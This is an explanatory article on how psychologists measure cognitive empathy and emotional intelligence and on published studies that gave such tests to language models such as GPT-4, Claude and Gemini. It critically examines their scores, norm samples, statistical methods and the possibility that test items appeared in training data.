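# Psychometric tests of cognitive empathy in language models

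## What is cognitive empathy, and how do psychologists test for it?

Cognitive empathy is the ability to work out what another person feels or thinks. A manager uses it when they read a colleague's curt reply and realise that the colleague resents losing a promotion, even if the manager stays calm. Affective empathy is feeling an emotion in response to another person's emotion. Psychologists have spent decades developing tests of both in people. Since 2023, researchers have also given some of these tests to large language models, the programs that chatbots such as ChatGPT use to produce text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time. How informative a model's score is depends on how the tests work in people and how much they rely on the test-taker being human.

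### Cognitive empathy and its neighbours

Definitions of cognitive empathy differ slightly. *The Psychometric Assessment of Empathy* (Brett, Becerra and colleagues, 2022) restricts it to inferring and recognising emotions, while *Revisiting the Association Between Self-Reported Empathy and Behavioral Assessments of Social Cognition* (Sunahara, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2022) also includes thoughts. Drawing on an earlier model, Brett and colleagues describe two ways to infer an emotion. An observer can start from perceptual cues, such as a facial expression or tone of voice, or from the situation. For example, someone who knows that a friend has just failed an exam can take the friend's perspective and infer disappointment without seeing the friend's face. A written test contains no faces or voices, so it mainly tests reasoning from situations.

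Brett and colleagues set two conditions for affective empathy. The observer's emotion has to match the other person's (joy at a rival's distress is not empathy), and the observer has to know that the emotion came from the other person. Someone who becomes gloomy because the people around them are gloomy, but does not realize that this is the cause, is experiencing emotional contagion instead.

Cognitive empathy overlaps with theory of mind, the capacity to work out what other people believe, want and intend. A well-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, in which a character believes something that the reader knows is untrue. Emotions are relevant because they depend on beliefs. For example, a traveller whose flight has been cancelled doesn't feel frustrated about it until she finds out. Sunahara and colleagues place theory of mind on a scale of social-cognitive abilities that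 ranges from recognising an expression to inferring feelings, thoughts and intentions in context.

The second related concept is ability emotional intelligence, which is skill at perceiving, understanding and managing emotions. Psychologists measure it with tasks that have right and wrong answers. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) treat accurate reasoning about emotions, their causes and their regulation as the core of ability emotional intelligence, and note that some researchers call this cognitive empathy. However, ability emotional intelligence also includes managing one's own emotions, which is not empathy.

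### The four-branch model

Peter Salovey and John Mayer proposed emotional intelligence as a form of intelligence in 1990. In 1997 they divided it into four areas of problem-solving, which they called branches and ordered from the most basic to the most complex. *The ability model of emotional intelligence* (Mayer, Caruso and Salovey, 2016) revised the model but kept the four branches.

| Branch | Ability | Typical test problem |
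|---|---|---|
| Perceiving emotions | Identifying emotions in oneself and others | Rate how strongly a face shows a given emotion |
| Facilitating thought | Using emotions to help thinking | Compare an emotion with a colour or a temperature |
| Understanding emotions | Naming emotions and knowing their causes, blends and consequences | Choose the emotion that an event will most likely produce |
| Managing emotions | Changing one's own or others' emotions to reach a goal | Choose the most effective action for someone who is upset |

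The best-known test of the whole model is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), a commercial test with 141 questions. According to *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, the test covers the understanding branch with two tasks, one about how emotions blend and one about how they change and develop. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (2025) introduces its successor, which keeps the four areas but renames "facilitating thought" as "connecting emotions".

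Most of the cognitive empathy that a written test can measure belongs to the understanding branch. Mayer and colleagues' list for this branch begins with labelling emotions. The abilities higher up are working out what led to an emotion and what will follow from it, understanding mixed emotions, and recognising likely transitions, such as from anger to satisfaction. Those near the top are predicting how a person would feel under certain conditions and recognising that cultures evaluate emotions differently.

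Mayer and colleagues warn against treating these kinds of problem as separate mental abilities. A reading test may include poems and instruction manuals, but people understand both with one verbal ability. To find out which abilities a test draws on, psychologists look at which scores rise and fall together across a sample of people.

### Asking people, and testing them

In a self-report questionnaire, respondents rate how well statements describe them. The Perth Empathy Scale, developed by Brett and colleagues, has twenty such statements. One statement on cognitive empathy is "Just by seeing or hearing someone, I know if they are feeling sad", and respondents answer on a five-point scale from "almost never" to "almost always". In a performance test, respondents instead solve problems and are scored on how correct their answers are.

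People's ratings of their own cognitive empathy only very weakly predict how well they do on tests of it. *Are self-report cognitive empathy ratings valid proxies for cognitive empathy ability?* (Murphy and Lilienfeld, 2019) pooled 85 studies with 14,327 participants and found that self-reported cognitive empathy accounted for about 1% of the variance in task performance. An older meta-analysis, which Sunahara and colleagues cite, found an average correlation of .12, equivalent to about 1.4% of the variance. Murphy and Lilienfeld also found that people's ratings of their cognitive empathy predicted their performance no better than their ratings of affective empathy did.

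Correlations in the two meta-analyses ranged from −.24 to .48, and Sunahara and colleagues suspected that earlier work had masked real links by combining different tasks and different components of empathy. They examined these separately in three studies with 2,376 participants in total, and still found little evidence of an association. How easily people recognised their own emotions predicted their performance better than how often they said they took other people's perspective.

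Mayer and colleagues argue that people lack the knowledge to grade themselves. Someone who does not know what a good answer to an emotional problem looks like cannot tell how often they reach one, so their self-rating reflects general confidence, self-esteem and wishful thinking. Sunahara and colleagues add that people describing how they generally are draw on settled beliefs about themselves rather than memories of particular occasions. O'Connor, Hill and colleagues (2019), in *The Measurement of Emotional Intelligence*, also distinguish typical behaviour, which questionnaires measure, from maximal performance, which ability tests measure. A person may read others very well when a test demands it but rarely make the effort at home. Questionnaires are also easy to fake.

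O'Connor and colleagues still recommend that non-specialists start with emotional intelligence questionnaires, because these tend to be more reliable than ability tests and correlate better with outcomes such as job performance. Questionnaires are useful for describing habits and self-confidence, but only a performance test could plausibly measure how accurately someone makes inferences about other people.

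### From a story to a score

The Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU) is a performance test for the understanding branch. Carolyn MacCann built it for a doctoral thesis, *New Approaches to Measuring Emotional Intelligence* (2006), and published it with Richard Roberts in *New Paradigms for Assessing Emotional Intelligence* (2008). In 36 of its 42 items, test-takers read about a situation and choose which of five emotions the person in it is most likely to feel. In the other six, they read the name of an emotion and say what probably caused it.

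Schlegel and colleagues reprint one item: "A supervisor who is unpleasant to work for leaves Alfonso's work." The respondent chooses whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The correct answer is relief.

Joy may look just as good, but it scores nothing because the answer key is based on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions follow from how people evaluate their situation. MacCann took the key from the psychologist Ira Roseman's version of the theory, which has seven dimensions of evaluation. *Test of Understanding Emotions*, another 42-item test built on the same model, lists them as unexpectedness, situational state, motivational state, probability, agency, control potential and problem type. The answer to the Alfonso item depends roughly on two of them, whether something good has arrived or something bad has gone away, and whether the outcome is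 certain. Roseman, Spindel and Jose (1990) assign joy to a reward that is certainly present, relief to a punishment that is certainly absent, and hope to outcomes still in doubt. The unpleasant supervisor has gone, so the correct answer is relief. Regret and sadness are wrong because they go with unwanted outcomes.

A respondent who picks relief gets one point, and any other choice gets none. The test score is the proportion of items answered correctly. O'Connor and colleagues explain that the test assesses fourteen emotions in abstract, private and work settings, so the same emotion appears more than once. In the private version for relief, a tiresome neighbour moves away.

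The item has limits that are easy to miss. Alfonso knows everything the reader knows, so it takes hardly any theory of mind in the strict sense. Nothing in the story shows whether he dreads the replacement. And joy is wrong only if one accepts the theory. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* objects that psychologists will not all agree on a single theory, and that theories usually fit the data imperfectly, so a key taken from one can mark sensible answers wrong. In *Test of Understanding Emotions*, respondents readily chose the answer that Roseman's model predicts for some emotions and had more trouble with others. (Other tests rest their keys on experts, on majority opinion or on the word of the person concerned.)

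### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

Reliability is the degree to which a score would come out the same if one repeated the measurement. The direct check is to test the same people twice; for the MSCEIT, O'Connor and colleagues report a correlation of .86 between sittings. Retesting is expensive and people remember their answers, so most studies estimate reliability from one sitting with Cronbach's alpha:

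$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

Here *k* is the number of items, σᵢ² is the variance of scores on item *i* across respondents, and σ_X² is the variance of respondents' total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. If people who get one item right tend to get the others right too, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1.

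Suppose five people take a four-item test.

| Person | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For an item scored right or wrong, the variance is the share of people who got it right times the share who got it wrong. That gives .16, .24, .24 and .16, which sum to .80. The totals have a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − .80/2) = .80. If each item stays exactly as hard but the correct answers are scattered among the five people, so that their totals are 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, the variance of the totals falls to .80. Alpha then falls to zero, even though the questions are the same and only the people answering them have changed.

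The item-total correlation applies the same idea to a single question. It is the correlation, across respondents, between the score on one item and the total test score, usually with that item left out of the total. For item 2 in the table it is .72. An item with a value near zero does not separate strong respondents from weak ones, and a negative value often means that the answer key is wrong or the wording misleads strong respondents.

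Real emotion tests vary widely on these measures. O'Connor and colleagues list alphas of .91 for the full MSCEIT and .77 for its understanding branch, and call the STEU's "sometimes borderline/low". The 19-item short form, the STEU-B, did have a low alpha, .41, when Schlegel and colleagues gave it to 94 adults online, and its average item-total correlation was .12. The standard deviation of the scores, .13, implies a standard error of .13 × √(1 − .41), or .10, which is about two items. The average respondent got 12 of the 19 right, and an equally good set of questions could easily have given the same person 9 or 15. Such a test can be used to compare the averages of large groups, but it gives little information about any one person.

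Noise also limits how strongly a test can correlate with anything else. The expected ceiling is the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. Noise explains only a small part of why questionnaires and performance tests correlate so weakly. With reliabilities of .9 for a questionnaire and .5 for a test, correcting for noise raises a correlation of .12 to .18, which means the two still share only about 3% of their variance.

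### Validity, with a vocabulary test for comparison

A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure, and psychologists assess it using several kinds of evidence.

Content validity is how well a test covers what it is meant to measure. The STEU's grid of fourteen emotions and three settings is a reasonable sample of everyday emotional situations, but the situations are all written and cover only one branch of the emotional intelligence model. The test doesn't measure how well someone reads faces or comforts others.

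To check convergent and discriminant validity, researchers give the same people other tests. Scores should correlate more with measures of the same attribute than with measures of different ones. The 94 adults who took the STEU-B for Schlegel and colleagues also took a 20-item vocabulary test and the GEMOK-Blends, in which respondents read a longer story and name the two emotions in it. The STEU-B correlated .45 with the GEMOK-Blends and .37 with vocabulary. The difference is in the expected direction but very small, and with a sample of 94 the 95% confidence intervals overlap heavily (about .27 to .60 and .18 to .53). In a parallel study by the same team, 91 other people took the same three tests. The two emotion tests correlated only .20, and the GEMOK-Blends correlated .18 with vocabulary. These correlations barely distinguish the emotion tests from the vocabulary test.

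The theory predicts some overlap with vocabulary, because emotional intelligence, if it is an intelligence, should correlate with the others. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* puts the expected correlation at around .60 after correction for unreliability. MacCann found a higher correlation among 181 psychology students, .73 between emotional understanding and management, taken together, and crystallised intelligence, the learned knowledge that vocabulary tests measure. A statistical model that kept the emotional abilities separate from crystallised intelligence still fitted the data better than one that merged them, and MacCann concluded that the emotional tests probably capture a new component within crystallised intelligence. The overlap seems to be greatest for the tests closest to cognitive empathy. Of the ability tests in *Measurement of ability emotional intelligence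 (EI)*, only the STEU and the MSCEIT's understanding branch correlated significantly with intelligence.

The evidence is most uneven for criterion validity, the power to predict relevant behaviour outside the test. In MacCann's first large study, with 207 psychology students, STEU scores explained a further 8% of the variance in psychology grades beyond vocabulary and personality, and a further 6% in how far students described their thinking as oriented towards emotions. Among 149 community volunteers, higher scores went with less anxiety. But in the study of 181 students, the STEU was unrelated to emotionally oriented thinking, loneliness, life satisfaction and stress. Psychology grades are also an odd criterion for empathy, since students can earn good ones without being helpful to their friends. Mayer and colleagues hold that ability scores predict single acts weakly, because motives,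 habits and social style also affect what people do, but that higher scores do go with better relationships over time.

### When the respondent is a language model

All of these methods assume a population of human respondents. In their review of the field, *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) define a psychological test as a set of items for measuring characteristics of human beings, and psychological testing as the measurement of individual differences. A language model is not a member of that population, and the methods work less well when researchers treat it as one.

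Alpha requires variance between respondents, and a single model provides none. A researcher can run the model many times, but the runs then differ because the model picks words with some randomness, and alpha was not meant to measure that kind of difference. Sometimes the scores don't vary at all. When Schlegel and colleagues ran the GEMOK-Blends ten times on DeepSeek V3 in the winter of 2024–25, the standard deviation of its score was 0.00. A researcher can also treat several models as a sample of respondents, but there are few models, and they learn from much the same text, so they are less independent of one another than 94 strangers.

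Norms have a similar problem when they are applied to language models. The STEU's norm sample, the group against which scores are compared, consisted of 200 Australian undergraduates with a mean score of .60 and a standard deviation of .13. A student who scores .73 is one standard deviation above the mean of a group with broadly similar lives and schooling. The same calculation can be done for a model, but it doesn't show how the model compares with its peers, because the sample consisted of people.

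Validity is harder to establish. Choosing relief for Alfonso counts as a sign of cognitive empathy only because, in people, such answers correlate with other answers and, to some extent, with conduct. Psychologists established those links in human samples, and they may not hold for a system that arrives at its answers differently, for example because its training data included the test, whose items and key are freely available online. The underlying issue is what Ye and colleagues call construct equivalence, which requires an attribute to mean the same thing in a model as in a person. It is a basic form of measurement invariance, the requirement that items relate to the attribute in the same way in every group under comparison. Researchers have not settled whether construct equivalence holds for language models. Until they do, a model's STEU score shows only how often it picked the keyed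 answer, and inferring cognitive empathy from that score requires evidence from models themselves.

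## Do language models outscore people on emotion tests, and is the comparison fair?

Leading language models have beaten the human average on most of the written emotion tests researchers have given them since early 2023. The size of the lead is much less certain. It depends on which group of people the models are compared with, and on one test a difference in scoring probably accounts for much of it.

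### The first results: ChatGPT and GPT-4

The Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale (LEAS) consists of twenty short scenes, such as a boss praising someone's work or a doctor telephoning with news of a mother's death. Respondents write in their own words what they would feel and what the other person would feel. A scorer follows a manual that gives few points for bodily sensations and urges to act, more for a single emotion, and most for blends of several emotions. For *ChatGPT outperforms humans in emotional awareness evaluations* (2023), Elyoseph, Hadar-Shoval and colleagues gave the scale to the free version of ChatGPT in January 2023. It scored 85 out of 100, while men in a French sample of 750 people had averaged 56 and women 59. A newer version scored 98 about four weeks later. The same group's follow-up, *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* (2024), reports 97 for both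 ChatGPT-4 and Bard, which was then Google's chatbot.

A high LEAS score reflects detail more than accuracy. In January, ChatGPT wrote that the praised worker would feel proud and accomplished, and in February it added validation, relief, motivation and confidence. Someone who just writes "proud" may understand the scene equally well but will get fewer points. Elyoseph and colleagues therefore had two psychologists rate how well ChatGPT's answers fitted the scenes. The average was 9.76 out of 10, but the psychologists did not rate any human answers. The researchers also replaced "you" with "human" in every scene, because a chatbot has no feelings to report. That makes the task closer to cognitive empathy, but people got half their marks for describing themselves, while ChatGPT got those marks for describing a stranger.

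GPT-4's results on the MSCEIT, the commercial test of the four-branch model, were more mixed. In *The Emotional Intelligence of the GPT-4 Large Language Model*, Vzorin, Bukinich and colleagues (2024) used the Russian version and left out the two sections with pictures, which GPT-4 could not yet handle well. They asked GPT-4 each question three times, each time in a new chat. Like IQ scores, MSCEIT scores have a human mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

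| Branch | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding emotions | 124 | 128 | 117 |
| Managing emotions | 108 | 103 | 110 |
| Facilitating thought | 85 | 86 | 88 |

Assuming normally distributed scores, GPT-4 scored higher than roughly 87 to 97% of people in understanding emotions but only 16 to 21% in using them to help thinking. Vzorin and colleagues suggest that the second skill, which includes matching emotions to physical sensations, draws on experience that people rarely write down, though this is a guess. The uneven scores matter for any claim that a model has "high emotional intelligence", because a test made only of understanding items would not have shown the weakness.

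After the third run, the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain 25 of its answers. Nineteen of the answers were the best available, but two psychologists judged the explanations for five of those nineteen to be meaningless. In one case, GPT-4 mostly restated the question. Vzorin and colleagues take this as a sign that the model produces its answers and explanations through different processes, though they note that children reasoning about mental states show a similar pattern.

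### Six models, five tests

Schlegel and colleagues ran the largest comparison so far, testing six models on five tests in December 2024 and January 2025. Two of the tests, the STEU (which contains the Alfonso item) and the GEMOK-Blends, measure the understanding of emotions. The GEMOK-Blends has twenty stories about pairs of emotions. The stories are at least 100 words long and contain clues such as a quickening heartbeat or an urge to sing.

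The other three tests are about managing emotions:

- In the Situational Test of Emotion Management (STEM), respondents read 44 short descriptions of someone who is angry, sad, afraid or disgusted, and choose the most effective of four actions.
- The Regulation part of the Geneva Emotional Competence Test (GECo) has 28 scenes from working life. Respondents pick two thoughts out of four. Two of the four are helpful, such as putting the problem into perspective, and two are harmful, such as blaming oneself. Each helpful choice earns half a point.
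- The Management part of the GECo has 20 scenes in which a colleague or client is upset. The five possible responses correspond to five styles of handling conflict, and a theory of conflict management determines which style is right in which circumstances.

The researchers pasted in the original instructions and as many questions as would fit in the chat window. Each model took each test ten times, in separate conversations. Marcello Mortillaro, one of the three authors, said in The Star's *Are you more emotionally intelligent than an AI chatbot?* (2025) that the team had not mentioned emotional intelligence to the models or told them that this was a test.

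| Test | ChatGPT-4 | ChatGPT-o1 | Copilot 365 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | Model mean | People (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | .72 | .85 | .78 | .77 | .77 | .81 | .78 | .60 (.13) |
| GEMOK-Blends | .80 | .87 | .85 | .87 | .83 | .90 | .85 | .67 (.18) |
| STEM | .75 | .83 | .79 | .75 | .76 | .80 | .78 | .52 (.07) |
| GECo Regulation | .87 | .89 | .92 | .89 | .78 | .82 | .86 | .56 (.11) |
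| GECo Management | .82 | .74 | .75 | .68 | .67 | .85 | .75 | .45 (.18) |
| All five | .79 | .84 | .82 | .79 | .76 | .84 | .81 | .56 |

Every model beat the human mean on every test. Newspapers reported the overall averages, 81% for the models and 56% for people, but these combine two rather different results. The models led by 18 percentage points on the STEU and the GEMOK-Blends, the tests closest to cognitive empathy, and by 26 to 30 on the three management tests. The average model scored 1.4 human standard deviations above the human mean on the STEU and 1.0 above it on the GEMOK-Blends. If human scores follow a normal curve, about one student in twelve would have outscored the average model on the STEU, and about one person in six on the GEMOK-Blends.

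The six models also tended to give the same answers. Schlegel and colleagues report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of .88 across 105 items. The five full tests contain 154 items, but 105 matches the total when short forms replace the full STEU and STEM. An ICC compares the variation between items with the variation between models on the same item. It is close to 1 when the models succeed and fail on the same items, and close to 0 when each model fails on different items. The article does not specify the type of ICC. If .88 describes the average of all six models, as one common version does, the agreement between any two models is only about .55.

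The models' mistakes overlapped much more than chance would produce. Shared training text could explain this, because models trained on the same descriptions of guilt and regret will tend to confuse the two on the same items. The answer key could also be at fault. When six models and many people choose a different answer from the keyed one, the item may be a bad one.

Items that were easier for people also tended to be easier for the models, with a correlation of .46. Schlegel and colleagues suggest on this basis that people and models may use the cues in a story in similar ways. The evidence is weak. The correlation leaves almost four-fifths of the variation in item difficulty unexplained. Some of the variation they share may come from pooling the five tests, since the GECo Management test was the hardest for both groups and the GEMOK-Blends was among the easiest for both. A confusing item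 will also be hard for almost any reader, whatever method they use to answer it.

*Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, the team's summary for general readers, concludes that cognitive empathy "appears well within their capabilities", which is a stronger claim than the correlations support. It adds that the stories were tidier than real conversations and that all five tests come from Australia and Switzerland.

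### Strange Stories, and pictures of eyes

In *Heartificial Intelligence*, Williams and Rosman (2025) tested eleven models between June and November 2024. The models ranged from TinyLlama, which has about a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to GPT-4o. The researchers gave them three performance tests and a questionnaire about affective empathy.

In the Strange Stories test, a character says something that is not literally true or does not have the intended effect, and the respondent explains why in free text. Williams and Rosman used stories about misunderstandings, white lies, persuasion and double bluffs, in which someone tells the truth because they expect not to be believed. This test requires more theory of mind than the Alfonso item because the characters know different things. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored a perfect 4.00 in all four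 categories. TinyLlama averaged 0.38. The standard deviations in the results (0.71, 1.41 and 2.12) match those of two scores one, two or three points apart, so each model seems to have taken the test only twice.

On the STEU, GPT-4o scored .80, Claude 3.5 Sonnet .73 and Gemini 1.5 Pro .71. Copilot and Llama-2-13B both scored .59, and the other small models ranged from .54 down to .15. Guessing among five answers gives .20, so the weakest models did no better than chance.

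The third test, the SEE-48, contains 48 pictures of the region around the eyes, eight for each of six emotions. Only three of the models could process images.

| Emotion | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | .63 | .81 | .56 | .66 |
| Disgust | .88 | .13 | .25 | .63 |
| Fear | .50 | .56 | .44 | .67 |
| Happiness | .94 | .06 | .38 | .70 |
| Sadness | 1.00 | .75 | .25 | .69 |
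| Surprise | 1.00 | .50 | .50 | .69 |
| Average | .83 | .47 | .40 | .67 |

The comparison group was 200 master's students in Milan. GPT-4o scored higher than the students on average but lower on anger and fear. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower than them on all six emotions. Gemini 1.5 Pro was better than the students at recognising anger, but it recognised happy eyes far less often than someone guessing among six emotions would. Williams and Rosman write that Gemini and GPT-4o were both better at identifying five of the emotions, but in their own table Gemini was ahead of the students only on anger and sadness.

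Two models with perfect scores on the Strange Stories thus failed most of the pictures. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (Parks, Atluru and colleagues, 2025) argues that a text-only test measures "linguistic affective competence", which is narrower than skill with emotions in general. The image results are old and come from models that had only recently begun to accept pictures, but they are still a reason to treat scores on written tests as evidence about written situations only.

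### Which people?

How impressive a score looks depends heavily on the norm sample. Schlegel and colleagues compared the models' STEU scores with the test's original norm sample, whose mean was .60. Williams and Rosman used 118 psychology students at the University of Sydney, whose mean was .71 with a standard deviation of .11. Both groups were Australian students taking the same test, yet their means differ by 11 points, more than half of the 18-point gap between people and models.

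The table below places several models from the two studies in both groups. The percentages assume that human scores follow a normal curve.

| Model | STEU score | Share of people below it, mean .60 | Share of people below it, mean .71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-o1 | .85 | 97% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | .80 | 94% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | .73 | 84% | 57% |
| ChatGPT-4 | .72 | 82% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .71 | 80% | 50% |
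| Copilot (Williams and Rosman) | .59 | 47% | 14% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro scores well above the average for one group of students and exactly at the average for the other. Williams and Rosman conclude that large models "consistently outperformed humans", including psychology students, but only GPT-4o clearly outscored their own norm sample on the STEU. Neither sample was drawn to represent the general population, so nobody knows which norm is closer to it.

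In the second part of their project, Schlegel and colleagues collected new data from 467 British and American adults, who took the original tests online along with new versions written by ChatGPT. They averaged 62% on the original tests. The University of Geneva's press release, *Could AI understand emotions better than we do*, states that people took the tests "in parallel" with the models and got 56%, but the article takes that figure from validation studies that other samples had completed years before.

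| Test | Models | People, earlier studies | Gap | People, new samples | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | .78 | .60 | .18 | .63* | .15 |
| GEMOK-Blends | .85 | .67 | .18 | .68 | .17 |
| STEM | .78 | .52 | .26 | .69* | .09 |
| GECo Regulation | .86 | .56 | .30 | .54 | .32 |
| GECo Management | .75 | .45 | .30 | .54 | .21 |

*Short form of the test.

The people in the new samples answered in the same decade as the models, and using their scores shrinks the average gap from 25 points to 19. But the short forms they took contain fewer than half of the original STEU and STEM questions. The researchers also removed participants who rushed, failed both attention checks or scored extremely low, which will have raised the averages a little.

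The drop on the STEM is the most striking, and the most likely reason is a difference in scoring. Schlegel and colleagues gave the models one point for the best answer and nothing for any other. Yan, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Psychometric Properties and Criterion Validity of STEU-B and STEM-B in Chinese Context*, explain that researchers usually score each STEM answer by the proportion of experts who chose it, and *Emotional intelligence and emotion information processing* describes similar expert weights for the short form. An answer that 60% of the experts chose therefore earns .60, and even a perfect set of answers averages well under 1 point per question.

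The spread of the old scores also suggests that they came from expert weights. If the 44 questions were scored right or wrong, with an average of .52, chance alone could produce a standard deviation of up to .075 among equally skilled people. The reported standard deviation is .07, which would leave almost no real differences between the 112 students. Yet *Emotional intelligence*, a review article, gives a Cronbach's alpha of .68 for the STEM in an Australian sample, which a test that picked up no real differences could not reach. If the .52 does come from expert weights, it is on a different scale from the models' .78, and the difference between them has no clear meaning. Schlegel and colleagues report that difference as an effect of 4.1 standard deviations, by far the largest of the five. Measured against their own online sample, the models' lead on the STEM is about 0.6 standard deviations.

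The new samples do not fix another problem with the two GECo tests. People taking them choose what they themselves would think or would most likely do, so their answers partly reflect habits, and many people who know that brooding is bad for them brood anyway. Someone who picked two thoughts at random on the Regulation test would score .50 on average, and the two human samples scored .56 and .54. Adults can probably tell helpful thoughts from harmful ones better than that, and were more likely being honest about their own thoughts. According to the article, the models had instructions to choose the correct option, so they may have been using their knowledge of which answers are best while people described themselves.

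Schlegel and colleagues treat the difference as a strength of the models. They argue that moods, fatigue and competing demands often keep people from performing at their best, while a model can apply its knowledge every time. This is a reasonable argument about the practical use of chatbots, but it implies that the human scores understate what people know. It also depends on a model behaving in a conversation as it does on a test.

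The comparison is weakest for the Strange Stories, because all the human groups in Williams and Rosman's table are children: pupils aged 5 to 12 in Australia and mainland China, 6- and 8-year-olds in the United Kingdom, and 6- to 9-year-olds in Pakistan. The "highest-performing human group", which the best models significantly outperformed, consists of 46 British eight-year-olds with an average score of 2.51. Williams and Rosman give the ages in the table and note that scores rise with age, but they refer only to "humans" in the abstract and headline conclusion.

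The two groups of children may have been scored on different scales. Australian pupils aged 5 to 12 averaged 1.86 for white lies, with little spread, while British six-year-olds averaged 2.51. A group that includes twelve-year-olds would be unlikely to score so much lower unless its answers earned at most 2 points per story and the British children's earned up to 4. If so, the Australian children's scores for white lies were nearly perfect, even though the table shows them at less than half of GPT-4o's. The numbers fit this explanation well, but only the original study of those children could confirm it.

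### Sixty runs are not sixty respondents

Schlegel and colleagues used t tests to compare the models with people. A t test divides the difference between two averages by its standard error, which shrinks as the number of independent observations grows. For the STEM they report 170 degrees of freedom, which is the number of observations minus two. The 172 observations are 112 students and ten runs of each of the six models. The same arithmetic works for the other four tests.

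Running one model ten times is closer to testing one person ten times than to testing ten people. DeepSeek V3 got the same GEMOK-Blends score on every run, yet it entered the analysis as ten separate results. Repeated runs help estimate how one model usually performs, but they add nothing to what is known about models in general. Counting them as extra respondents makes the p-values smaller than the evidence justifies.

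A more cautious analysis would use one average per model. On the STEU, that leaves six numbers between .72 and .85, with a mean of .78 and a 95% confidence interval of about .74 to .83. The interval lies above both human norms, .60 and .71, so the main finding still holds for these models. This calculation still assumes that the six are a random sample from some population of models, but they were popular products from a single winter. Reporting each model's score and where it would fall among people is simpler and requires fewer assumptions.

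Williams and Rosman's statistical tests have a related weakness, because they seem to compare only a few averages per group. To compare the best models with the British eight-year-olds, they used a Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in another. They report U = 16, the largest possible value when each group contains four numbers, so the test seems to have compared four category averages with four others rather than models with 46 children. On the SEE-48, they found no significant difference between GPT-4o's average of .83 and the students' .67. The statistics there fit a comparison of six averages with six others, which could detect only a very large and consistent difference, so the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o and the students were equally good.

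### Had the models seen the answers?

The STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends items are all freely available online. MacCann and Roberts published the first two sets together, and the third is on a publisher's website. A model that has read a test during training may recall the answers instead of working them out, which researchers call contamination. A person who had studied the answer key beforehand would be excluded from any norm sample. Schlegel and colleagues do not discuss contamination among their study's limitations.

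Schlegel and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence against simple memorisation. A model that had memorised the STEU's answer key should get nearly everything right, but the six models missed between 15 and 28% of the questions. The models also did no worse on the GECo Regulation test, whose items are under copyright, so the paper prints only summaries of most of them. After a correction for guessing, the models average about .72 on both the Regulation test and the STEU, and .71 on the STEM. These results are far from proof, because copyrighted text often ends up in training data and the Regulation test may just be easier for a model. A thought such as "your boss is always unfair to you" is recognisably unhelpful even without the story.

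Researchers in the earlier studies took more direct precautions. Elyoseph and colleagues believed that the LEAS questions were not freely available online, and pointed out that a free-text test has no list of right answers to memorise. They also wrote five new scenes, such as a person finding out that a friend went to a party without them, and ChatGPT scored 24 out of 25. Five scenes is a small sample, and they were meant to resemble the originals, but a model relying on memorised answers should have done noticeably worse.

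Vzorin and colleagues chose the Russian MSCEIT because models learn from much less Russian text than English, and they state that the questions were new to GPT-4. They could not verify this because OpenAI does not disclose its training data, and a model can apply what it learned in one language to another. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 was better at English, so it might have scored higher on the English original.

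Researchers could test for recall on the STEU by writing new items from the same appraisal theory, or by altering the old ones so that a different emotion becomes correct. For example, if the item said only that Alfonso's supervisor might leave, the correct answer would change from "relief" to "hope", and a model's still answering "relief" would be a sign of recall. None of these studies ran such a check. Contamination may therefore have raised the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends scores by an unknown amount, though the LEAS evidence makes it unlikely that models do well on emotion tests only because the tests were in their training data.

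### More recent scores

Newer models have since replaced all of those tested in the two main studies. Fang, Xu and colleagues (*The Personalization Trap*, 2025) ran fifteen models on the STEU as a baseline for an experiment on chatbots that remember facts about their users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 91% right, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 90B each got 85%.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because they come from a shortened test. Nine annotators first looked for questions whose answer might reasonably depend on who the person in the story is. Fang and colleagues dropped any question that at least a fifth of the annotators flagged, which removed nine of the 42 items. There is no published human average for the remaining 33, so neither .60 nor .71 is a proper benchmark for them. The removal of more than a fifth of the items also suggests that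 the test's answer key may not hold for everyone, as it is supposed to.

The missing items cannot account for all the differences from earlier results. Schlegel and colleagues reported a score of .81 for DeepSeek V3, or about 34 correct answers out of 42. Even if it had answered all nine discarded questions correctly, it should still have had 25 of the remaining 33 right. Fang and colleagues reported 70%, or about 23. Something else must have changed, perhaps the prompt, the settings or the version of the model.

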